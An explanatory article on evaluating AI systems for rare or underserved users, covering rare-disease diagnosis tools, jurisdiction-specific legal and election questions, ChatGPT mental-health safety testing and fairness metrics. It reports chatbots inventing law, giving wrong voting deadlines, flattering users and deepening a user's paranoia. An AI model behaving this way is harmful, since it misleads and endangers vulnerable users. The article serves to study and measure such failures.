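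RaDaR also made doctors more confident when they were wrong. Doctors with RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for doctors with search alone. That could delay the right diagnosis if a doctor stops looking. The trial does not show whether a specialised model is more useful than a general chatbot, because the control group had neither. The doctors were fairly junior, with a median of four years' experience, and specialists might have gained less.

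### Before anyone suspects a rare disease

RaDaR might also shorten the wait for a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues gave it the past records of 113 patients, one visit at a time. In 61.1% of cases, it listed the right disease before the patient's doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. This could have saved an average of 1.9 months. That is small compared with the average of 46 months between the first symptoms and the doctors' suspicion. However, about 40 of those months passed before the patients reached the hospitals in the study. A tool might save more time at a local clinic, where most patients do not have a rare disease.

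A tool for such clinics must also avoid too many false alarms. One part of RareLens uses the information available at a first visit to estimate whether a patient has any rare disease. In tests, it flagged 77.8% of patients who had one and 6.5% of those who did not. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease. But more than a quarter of the patients in the dataset had one, a far higher share than a local clinic would see.

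Suppose that 1% of a clinic's 10,000 patients have an undiagnosed rare disease. The system would correctly flag 78 of those 100 patients, but it would also flag about 640 of the other 9,900, so only about 11% of its warnings would be right. The warnings could still be useful if a cheap second check were available, but without one they could cause a lot of worry and unnecessary testing.

Most diagnostic benchmarks cannot measure this problem, because every patient in them has a rare disease. Chimirri and colleagues even told the model in their prompts that the disease was genetic. Someone who asks a chatbot about joint pain gives it no such hint. A model that did well on these benchmarks by favouring rare diagnoses could alarm many people with common conditions. A fair test for patients would include people with rare and common conditions, describe their symptoms in everyday language, and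 count false alarms as well as missed diseases.

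## Uncommon legal situations

A common legal problem can become rare once its location is specified. Many tenants want to know how long a landlord can keep their deposit, but the answer depends on which jurisdiction's law applies. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from Americans is about a deposit. Wyoming has less than 0.2% of the US population, so fewer than two requests in a million would be about a deposit in Wyoming.

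*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, labels a question "region-conditional" if people in several regions could ask it but the correct answer would depend on the region. Its examples include speed limits, tax thresholds and time limits for bringing a lawsuit.

### How place and date change the answer

An Arizona voter might ask whether they can vote anywhere in their county or only at their assigned precinct. Each county chooses its own system, according to the US Supreme Court in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021). Some counties let people vote at any of their voting centres, while others assign each voter to a precinct and don't count ballots cast in the wrong one. Telling a voter in one of these precinct-based counties that they can vote anywhere in the county could therefore lead them to cast a ballot that isn't counted.

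The correct answer can also depend on the date. Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election to fix a postal ballot signature that did not match the one on file, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the law moved the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November.

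*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) collected the statutes of all 50 US states (488 million words) and the regulations of 45 states (another 268 million). State law is therefore well recorded, unlike many languages, but any one rule may appear only a few times in a model's training data.

### Invented law in earlier models

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how often chatbots invent law. They drew 5,000 random cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most cases begin. They then asked four models 14 kinds of question, ranging from which court had decided a case to what legal principle the case established.

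The researchers could check answers to nine kinds of question against legal databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice and counted an invention if the two answers contradicted each other, which misses any error a model repeats. On the checkable questions, GPT-4 invented answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time.

Models invented the least about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Part of this difference came from questions that asked which court decided a case. A case's citation shows the level of court, which is enough to identify the Supreme Court but leaves 94 possible district courts.

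Among the appeals courts, models did best on the one that covers California and well on the one that covers New York. They tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. For three of the four models, made-up answers about Supreme Court cases fell sharply once a case was among the most influential tenth, judged by how other cases cite it. But a court's reputation does not fully predict how well models do. They did worst on the appeals court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers often consider the most influential.

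These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and answered from memory. The questions were also ones a lawyer would ask, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case, which a tenant with a broken boiler does not need to know.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, used questions closer to what ordinary people ask. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, removed clues to the location, and asked three models from late 2024 for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked the answers against the actual law and found errors in 45% of those for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection, but the rates of serious errors were 24%, 37% and 46% respectively.

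For Sydney, the models were more accurate on national law than on state law. They cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and got it wrong every time, but made errors in only 39% of their answers about Australia's national employment act. This fits the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models learn a fact better when more documents mention it, although Curran and colleagues could not inspect the training data. How a place organises its law may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, perhaps because California puts much of its law into a few large codes.

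### Election questions with web search

Web search should help, because a model can look up the current rule instead of having to memorise it. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six chatbots with search switched on. They asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 questions were ones a voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return their ballot, and five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims.

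In English, 71% of the models' answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter needed or were unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark ranged from 61% to 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mostly because of omissions. The researchers tested the models that consumers get for free, so stronger paid models might do better.

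Many of the errors came from changes in the law. Five of the six chatbots gave the old Arizona deadline for fixing a signature. In at least one language, all six said that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot just for a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina all had low scores, and all three have complicated rules that had recently changed. Population does not explain these results, since Ohio is one of the largest states, yet only 52% of answers about it were accurate and complete. In Arizona, the best model reached only 70%, which suggests that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was probably available but weaker models failed to find or apply it.

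Models also left out facts that they could supply when asked directly. Utah requires postal voters to give a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. Models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when asked about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting. The broader questions matter more for voters who have never heard of the rule, because they would not know to ask about it.

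The chatbots handled the leading questions much better, refuting the false or misleading claims in 91% of English responses. They did best on claims about past election fraud, which journalists had already covered extensively, whereas obscure deadlines get far less attention.

The institute chose these ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change, so the test probably overstates errors across the country. It also asked each question only once, so small differences between models or states mean little. But other civic questions may get worse answers, because elections attract unusually good official guidance and news coverage. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that when the Open Data Institute tested chatbots on questions about British public services, the quality of answers varied most for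 specialised or less common questions. The chatbots rarely replied that they did not know.

### What legal benchmarks cover

Testing every jurisdiction takes a lot of work because someone has to establish the right answers. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling the differences between states' unemployment insurance laws. Hariri and Ho turned one of these compilations into LaborBench, a benchmark of 3,700 questions.

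*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that search state law on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, two commercial products for lawyers, answered 58% and 64% correctly. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a specialised tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83%.

Some of STARA's apparent errors came from gaps in the government's compilation, which missed self-employment schemes, or laws allowing them, in five states. Correcting such gaps raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Government lawyers missed some laws after six months' work, so a small team writing a test for dozens of jurisdictions probably will too.

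LaborBench covers one area of law in every state, while other benchmarks cover more areas in fewer places. *CrossLex* (2026) covers five areas, including family and labour law, in China, California and Germany, and includes some wrong options designed to detect models that confuse jurisdictions. *LEXam* (2025) takes its questions from 340 law exams. These benchmarks would give a tenant in Wyoming or Nairobi little help in deciding which chatbot to trust.

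Exam questions also differ from the questions that people without a lawyer ask. Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a mother who asked ChatGPT for help after her son's school suspended him for ten days. ChatGPT responded that the school had probably violated federal law, and it drafted a threatening letter. The legal claim was wrong, but she had no easy way to know that.

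About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer, according to figures cited by Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. They argue that legal benchmarks measure best-case performance, because an expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. When they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 exam questions, the scores of three small, older models generally fell.

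Some legal benchmarks don't have this fault, although Lou and Shin write that every one they know of does. Hariri and Ho mention a Chinese collection of 1,543 questions from people without legal training. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 432 Chinese civil judgments to create simulated conversations between clients and lawyers, each in two versions, one complete and one missing crucial facts. They also asked 16 students to read about real cases and describe them from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other students included 68.1%.

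### The right answer for the wrong place

A model can also accurately describe a law from the wrong jurisdiction. A tenant in Sydney who doesn't say where they live might get a correct account of California's 21-day limit for returning deposits. The tenant could look up the law, find that it exists, and still not realize that it doesn't apply to them.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models assume when a prompt gives no location. They tested seven models from American and Chinese developers on 60 topics, such as legal protections against discrimination. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. All seven models leaned towards US rules in English and China's rules in Chinese.

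Without that instruction, the models were more cautious. American models relied on US rules alone in 29.2% of their responses to English prompts, and most of their other responses compared several countries or kept to general principles. The prompts were also bare phrases, so the study cannot show how often models make this mistake when someone describes a real problem.

A user's language doesn't reliably show which country they are in. An immigrant in Germany may write in English, and a student in Canada may write in Chinese. Even an English speaker in Canada can get advice based on the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

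If a benchmark's questions are based on American law without saying so, a model that wrongly assumes every user is American will score well, while one that asks for the user's location will get no credit.

### Should a model ask where the user is?

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. It recommends a reply that offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the tenant's location and the date they gave notice before stating any deadline. It rejects a reply that states one deadline as if it applied everywhere, and one that refuses to discuss housing law. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that asks users to select their location before asking for details of their problem.

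Frequent questions would be tiresome, and Wang and Suresh warn that they could burden newcomers who do not yet know the local institutions. They suggest a model should ask only when the answer depends heavily on place, or else begin by stating which country's rules it assumes. An app could use the device's location instead, but this can mislead. For example, an Arizona voter living overseas still needs Arizona's rules.

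None of these studies measures how often current models ask for a missing location. De la Fuente and colleagues named the state in their questions, and Wang and Suresh did not count requests for a location separately. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who studied missing facts about a dispute. In a pilot test, three advanced models told users about missing crucial information only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time and went straight to predicting the verdict 34.4% to 41.3% of the time.

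In the main test, the researchers instructed models to ask a question whenever they needed more information. Claude Opus 5 was the best at distinguishing complete accounts from incomplete ones, but it scored only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The instruction also made models more likely to ask when they already had enough information.

A similar test for location could leave out the place, give credit for a clarifying question, then supply the place and grade the final answer. The last step is necessary because a model may get the law wrong even when it has the user's location, as the Sydney results show. The test should also include questions whose answers are the same everywhere, so that a model could not score well by always responding with a clarifying question.

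## Mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices. Mania is a state of extreme energy and agitation that can also involve delusions. The paper also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap.

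| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. By November 2026 the number had reached 1.2 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. The last column uses the 2025 rates, which may have changed since then.

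These figures measure how many users show signs of a crisis in a single week, not whether ChatGPT caused the crisis or answered badly. If different people were affected every week, up to 3.6% of users could show signs of psychosis or mania over a year (52 × 0.07%), but the true figure must be lower because many episodes last longer than a week.

On a score averaged over weekly users, a model that failed everyone in the first row would lose only 0.07 percentage points.

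### Finding rare conversations

OpenAI first writes what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the signs of a crisis and to good and bad replies. One principle is that ChatGPT should not affirm delusions. If a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT should take the fear seriously without agreeing that this is happening. Automated systems then flag users' conversations that may fit the guides. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' answers.

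As with screening for rare diseases, even a very accurate classifier will raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Of a million users, 700 have such signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. Only 630 of the 1,629 people it flags, or 39%, actually have such signs.

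Counting the flagged users would therefore give a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true one. Researchers can correct for this if they know how accurate the classifier is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

But a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If the researchers believed the rate was 0.1% when it was really 0.05%, they would subtract too much and get 0.014%, a fifth of the true figure.

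Clinicians can estimate the number of false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. In this example, the classifier misses 70 people among the more than 998,000 it does not flag. A clinician would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 unflagged users, on average, to find one of them.

OpenAI says it must accept false alarms to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. It did not publish its classifiers' accuracy or say whether it had corrected the 0.07% for false alarms. The figure is therefore a useful rough guide to scale, but a later estimate of 0.05% or 0.1% would not by itself show that the true rate had changed.

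False alarms also take up human reviewers' time. With 1.2 billion users, the classifier in the example would flag almost two million people a week, about 1.2 million of them wrongly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read.

### Results on tests chosen to be hard

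A random sample of a few thousand conversations would contain hardly any emergencies, so OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. It used more than 1,000 of these conversations for each kind of risk. Other AI models graded the replies against OpenAI's guides, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with its October update. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of replies that complied with the guides. The last two show how far the rate of non-compliant replies fell, first on the test and then, by OpenAI's estimate, in live traffic.

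| Area | August | October | Fall on the test | Fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Clinicians also compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering its users. They found that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired replies in mental-health conversations, 42% fewer in conversations involving emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in those involving self-harm and suicide. These figures differ from those in the table because the table uses a different model as its baseline.

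The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Two people who each marked half the replies as bad at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is better than chance but far from consensus. A score of 92% therefore means that the model nearly always followed OpenAI's guides, not that any given psychiatrist would be satisfied with 92% of its replies.

### Why hard tests do not give the everyday failure rate

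OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which almost guaranteed the older model a low score. Suppose testers collect 1,000 conversations in which model A gave a bad reply. If model B fails just as often overall but in different conversations, it will do much better on these 1,000 than A did. Part of the rise from 27% to 92% could come from this selection. The estimated 65% fall in bad replies in live traffic is better evidence that the model improved, because OpenAI did not select that traffic for the old model's failures.

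Estimating a model's failure rate in ordinary use from its test score also requires knowing how common the hard conversations are. If a model fails in 8% of hard conversations with people in crisis and 0.5% of the others, its overall failure rate is 0.65% if hard conversations make up 2% of the total, and 2% if they make up 20%. OpenAI does not give this share, and it states that its test error rates do not represent average traffic.

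In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared test results with real conversations for Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. They first asked Ash 30 test questions about suicide, 100 times each. It answered directly 11.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for GPT-5. They then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians found three in which a user who mentioned self-harm received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. That is 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of those an AI judge had flagged for possible risk. They found no such failures for users at risk of suicide.

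The contrast is not entirely fair because Stamatis and colleagues tested the Ash model without the separate classifier that displays crisis resources in the app, so extra safeguards explain some of the difference. Direct answers can also be acceptable. GPT-5 always answered the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk and never answered the most dangerous ones. In the audit, clinicians read only conversations that the AI judge had flagged and the app's classifier had not. They could not find cases that both had missed, so the researchers call their result a lower bound. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

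A new model can score worse than its predecessor on hard tests without appearing worse in live traffic. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from a newer kind of test, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. The share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users.

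That reassurance is fairly weak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such trials are relatively small and the failures extremely rare, so the results have wide error bars. If 0.03% of replies are bad, 100,000 replies will contain about 30 bad ones, and a modest increase could easily go unnoticed. The new model may also be worse only in unusual conversations that the trial hardly included. Both results would then be correct, but the hard test would be more useful as a warning.

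OpenAI has since tried to forecast how often a model will fail in everyday use before releasing it. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past GPT-5.5 conversations and graded the results automatically. It predicted that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. This is the closest thing to a published failure rate for ordinary use, but it covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the automatic grades may be imprecise for such rare failures.

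It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT fails people who are in crisis. A rough estimate would be the failure rate divided by the share of messages that show signs of a crisis, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this until the company publishes both figures on the same basis. Dividing the 0.02% failure rate by OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania gives an impossible 200%. The two figures come from different years and classifiers, and the failure rate probably also includes replies to people with milder signs, such as an isolated delusion.

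### Risk that builds up over time

Rewriting only the last reply also leaves out one of the main dangers, that a model may gradually make a user's beliefs worse. Fortune (2025) describes a ChatGPT user named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness but spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. A test of single replies could miss such a case because each reply may look harmless without the ones before it.

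OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes to deal with risk that emerges slowly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when it answers a request that would otherwise seem ordinary. For signs spread over several conversations, a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time if a serious concern arises.

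In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so the share of replies that remained unsafe can't be worked out from these figures. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first leaves four times as many unsafe replies.

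The safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some summaries contained mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a user with unwarranted suspicion. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

These changes concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They were not designed for delusions that grow over several weeks, as Brooks's did, unless the user also shows signs of wanting to hurt someone.

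### What outsiders can check

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, wants the company to prove that its models have become safer. In an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he objected that OpenAI had published its prevalence figures without earlier ones for comparison. He called for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube and Reddit publish on other safety problems. Raicu also quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good.

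The objection about earlier figures is right for prevalence, but OpenAI did compare the behaviour of its old and new models. For live traffic, it gave only percentage reductions, without the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% of crisis conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Outsiders can test a model by writing to it themselves. A lab at MIT that had earlier worked with OpenAI found the newer model significantly better in simulated crises, according to a New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website. But Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an outside report on a failure in parental alerts,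 a feature that tests of the model's replies would not examine. These outside tests can reveal faults but, like OpenAI's hard tests, cannot show how often real users encounter them.

Researchers can also study people who have come to harm. Adler, for example, read Brooks's complete chat logs. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Clinicians told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range suggests that far more people could be vulnerable than OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% includes. The two figures are compatible, because most people who are prone to delusions are not in an emergency in any given week.

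Hospital records provide evidence independent of company data. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Many of them would have had no diagnosis to disclose, so a developer could not protect them just by asking users about their medical history. But hospital records cover only people who seek or receive treatment, and they do not show how many others used a chatbot without harm.

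Only someone with access to ChatGPT's traffic can check the prevalence estimates, the classifiers' errors or the reported improvements in live use. The Ash audit partly shows how to do this without publishing private conversations. Users opted in, a university ethics board approved the study, and clinicians reviewed transcripts with identifying details removed. In a stronger audit of ChatGPT, clinicians whom OpenAI did not choose would read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones. Because missed cases are so rare, the unflagged sample would have to be very large or concentrate on conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold for flagging.

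## Combining many small groups into one score

A developer that tested its model on many languages, disabilities, rare diseases and local laws would have hundreds of separate scores. It would need to combine them to decide whether a new model serves tail users better than the old one. Any combined score depends on which groups the developer includes, how it measures the service each group gets, and how much weight it gives each group.

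The choice of groups can change the result before anyone tests a model. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, covers over 60% of the world's population counting only native speakers, and over 99% counting second-language speakers too. Someone who knows a little English counts as covered in the larger figure, even if they could describe an illness properly only in a language the benchmark leaves out.

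### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that makes all three choices explicit. Its measure of service is utility, *u*, which is a system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. When the best possible performance is unknown, they divide by the score of the best-served language, which then gets a utility of 1 even if the system serves it poorly.

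For the weights, Blasi and colleagues considered two views of fairness. If people count equally, a language's weight should be proportional to its number of speakers, *n*. If languages count equally, every weight should be the same. A single exponent, *t*, covers both views and everything in between:

weight of a language = n^t / (sum of n^t over all languages)

global metric = sum of (weight × u) over all languages

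People count equally at *t* = 1, where n^t is the number of speakers, and languages count equally at *t* = 0, where n^t is 1 for every language. The metric runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where everyone has perfect technology. The table shows an example with three languages.

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight at t = 1 | Weight at t = 0.5 | Weight at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
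| Large | 900 million | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 90 million | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Small | 10 million | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **Global metric** | | | **0.92** | **0.85** | **0.65** |

The same technology scores anywhere from 0.65 to 0.92. Each speaker of the small language counts about 9.5 times as much as each speaker of the large one at *t* = 0.5, and 90 times as much at *t* = 0.

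The exponent also determines which improvements raise the metric most. At *t* = 1, doubling the small language's utility to 0.60 adds 0.003 to the metric, whereas raising the large language's utility from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 0.009. At *t* = 0, the first improvement adds 0.1 and the second about 0.003. When Blasi and colleagues applied the metric to real systems, the priorities at *t* = 1 were Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At intermediate values they were languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and at values near 0 they were languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

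Real scores can differ far more than those in the example. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) collected results from many language systems and calculated the metric for each task. For finding names of people and places in text, the score was 0.4489 with people counted equally and 0.0067 with languages counted equally.

Both figures are easy to interpret, since one describes the average speaker and the other the average language. An intermediate value describes neither, but it can help set priorities. Song and colleagues use *t* = 0.4 to rank the most under-served languages, which for this task were Mandarin, Western Punjabi and Wu Chinese.

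Any value of *t* below 1 also makes the score depend on how people are divided into groups. If linguists reclassified the small language as two languages with 5 million speakers each, its speakers' combined weight before rescaling would rise by 41% at *t* = 0.5 and double at *t* = 0. Lists of rare diseases raise the same problem, because some divide conditions more finely than others.

Developers could instead weight languages by current use or economic importance. Weighting by use would favour English, which dominated the chatbot conversations that Zahra and colleagues sampled. Hakimov and colleagues measure a language's economic importance by multiplying the GDP of each country where it is official by the share of the population that speaks it, then adding the results. This may help a company decide where to sell, but it is a poor measure of need. Blasi and colleagues found that the GDP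 associated with a language predicted the number of research papers about it better than its number of users did, so weighting by GDP would largely repeat existing priorities.

### Measuring inequality between groups

An average doesn't show how evenly a system serves different languages. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed measuring this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average gap between two languages' scores, taken over all pairs (including each language with itself), divided by twice the average score. It is 0 when all languages score the same and close to 1 when a system works in only one of many languages. For the three languages above, it is 0.22.

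The coefficient's main flaw is that it treats equally bad service as perfect equality. If all three languages had a utility of 0.30, it would be 0. Halving the original scores would leave it at 0.22. Khanuja and colleagues list this as a desirable property, and it makes sense for incomes measured in different currencies, but a system that is half as useful in every language is worse. Measured inequality can also rise when service improves for some users and worsens for none. For example, raising the large language's utility from 0.95 to 1 would increase the coefficient to 0.23.

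Models sometimes serve all groups about equally poorly. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports each model's average performance and its relative spread, the standard deviation across results divided by the average. Two older models, MuRIL and XGLM, had nearly the same relative spread (0.08 and 0.10), but MuRIL averaged 1.21 on the study's scale and XGLM averaged 0.73, the second lowest of the 13 results.

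Missing test data can also largely determine the Gini coefficient. Khanuja and colleagues studied 22 Indian languages and English, and found that better average scores hardly changed the coefficient. They concluded that models were making the "rich richer". On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two models averaged 74.1% and 78.7% but had the same coefficient, 0.88. Only three of the 23 languages had test data for this task, and the other 20 counted as zero. Even identical scores in the three tested languages would have given 20/23, or 0.87, so no model could have lowered the coefficient much.

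The same is true of GlobalBench. Its name-finding results cover 60 of 6,671 languages. Because untested languages count as zero, the coefficient could not have been below 0.991, and the reported value was 0.992. This scoring rewards people who build new tests, as Song and colleagues intended, but it mixes a system's quality with the coverage of its tests. Developers would do better to report the two separately.

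### Scoring the worst-served users

The worst-group score is the lowest score of any group, which is 0.30 in the three-language example. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it shows a problem when every group gets equally bad service. But it depends only on the lowest-scoring group, and dividing people into finer groups can lower the score but never raise it.

A less extreme alternative is the average over the worst-served fraction of users. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) define this as the worst average for any subpopulation that contains at least a chosen share of people, α. They show that it equals conditional value at risk, which investors use to measure average loss in the worst cases. To calculate it, testers rank people by the service they can expect and average over the bottom α.

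In the three-language example, the worst-served 1% of speakers have an average utility of 0.30. The worst-served 10% average 0.66, because they also include all speakers of the medium language. At 100%, the measure becomes the ordinary average, 0.92. Testers can also set a minimum acceptable average and find the smallest worst-served share of people whose average reaches it. With a minimum of 0.80, that share is about 19%, so every subpopulation at least that large gets acceptable service on average.

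The ranking has to use the model's expected score for each kind of user, not its scores on individual answers. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly for every kind of user, averaging the worst 20% of answers gives a score of zero, even though no kind of user is badly served. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how well a model does for people with given traits, such as age and race, and then average those estimates over the worst-served people.

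### One large group and 500 small ones

Suppose that half of all users belong to one large group and the rest to 500 small groups, each with 0.1% of users. Three models all score 0.95 for the large group but differ in the small ones:

- Model A scores 0.80 for every small group.
- Model B scores 0.95 for 400 small groups and 0.20 for the other 100.
- Model C scores 0.90 for 499 small groups and 0.10 for the last one.

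| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users (t = 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average over groups (t = 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pooled tail score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average over the worst-served 10% of users | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Worst-group score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Model B fails a tenth of its users, but the two averages and the pooled tail score don't distinguish it from model A. The Gini coefficient does, but a model that scored 0.20 for everyone would also get a perfect Gini coefficient of 0.00.

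The worst-group score puts model C last, even though C serves 99.9% of users at least as well as A does. The average over the worst-served 10% puts C first, but it almost completely hides the one group that C fails. In a product with a billion users, that group would be a million people. Averaging over the worst-served 0.1% would reveal the failure, but testers would need accurate scores for very small groups.

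### Should developers report a pooled tail score?

The best argument for a pooled tail score is that it shows progress for tail users that would barely change the overall average. It also includes groups with too few test cases to score reliably on their own. A developer cannot raise it by improving answers only for typical users.

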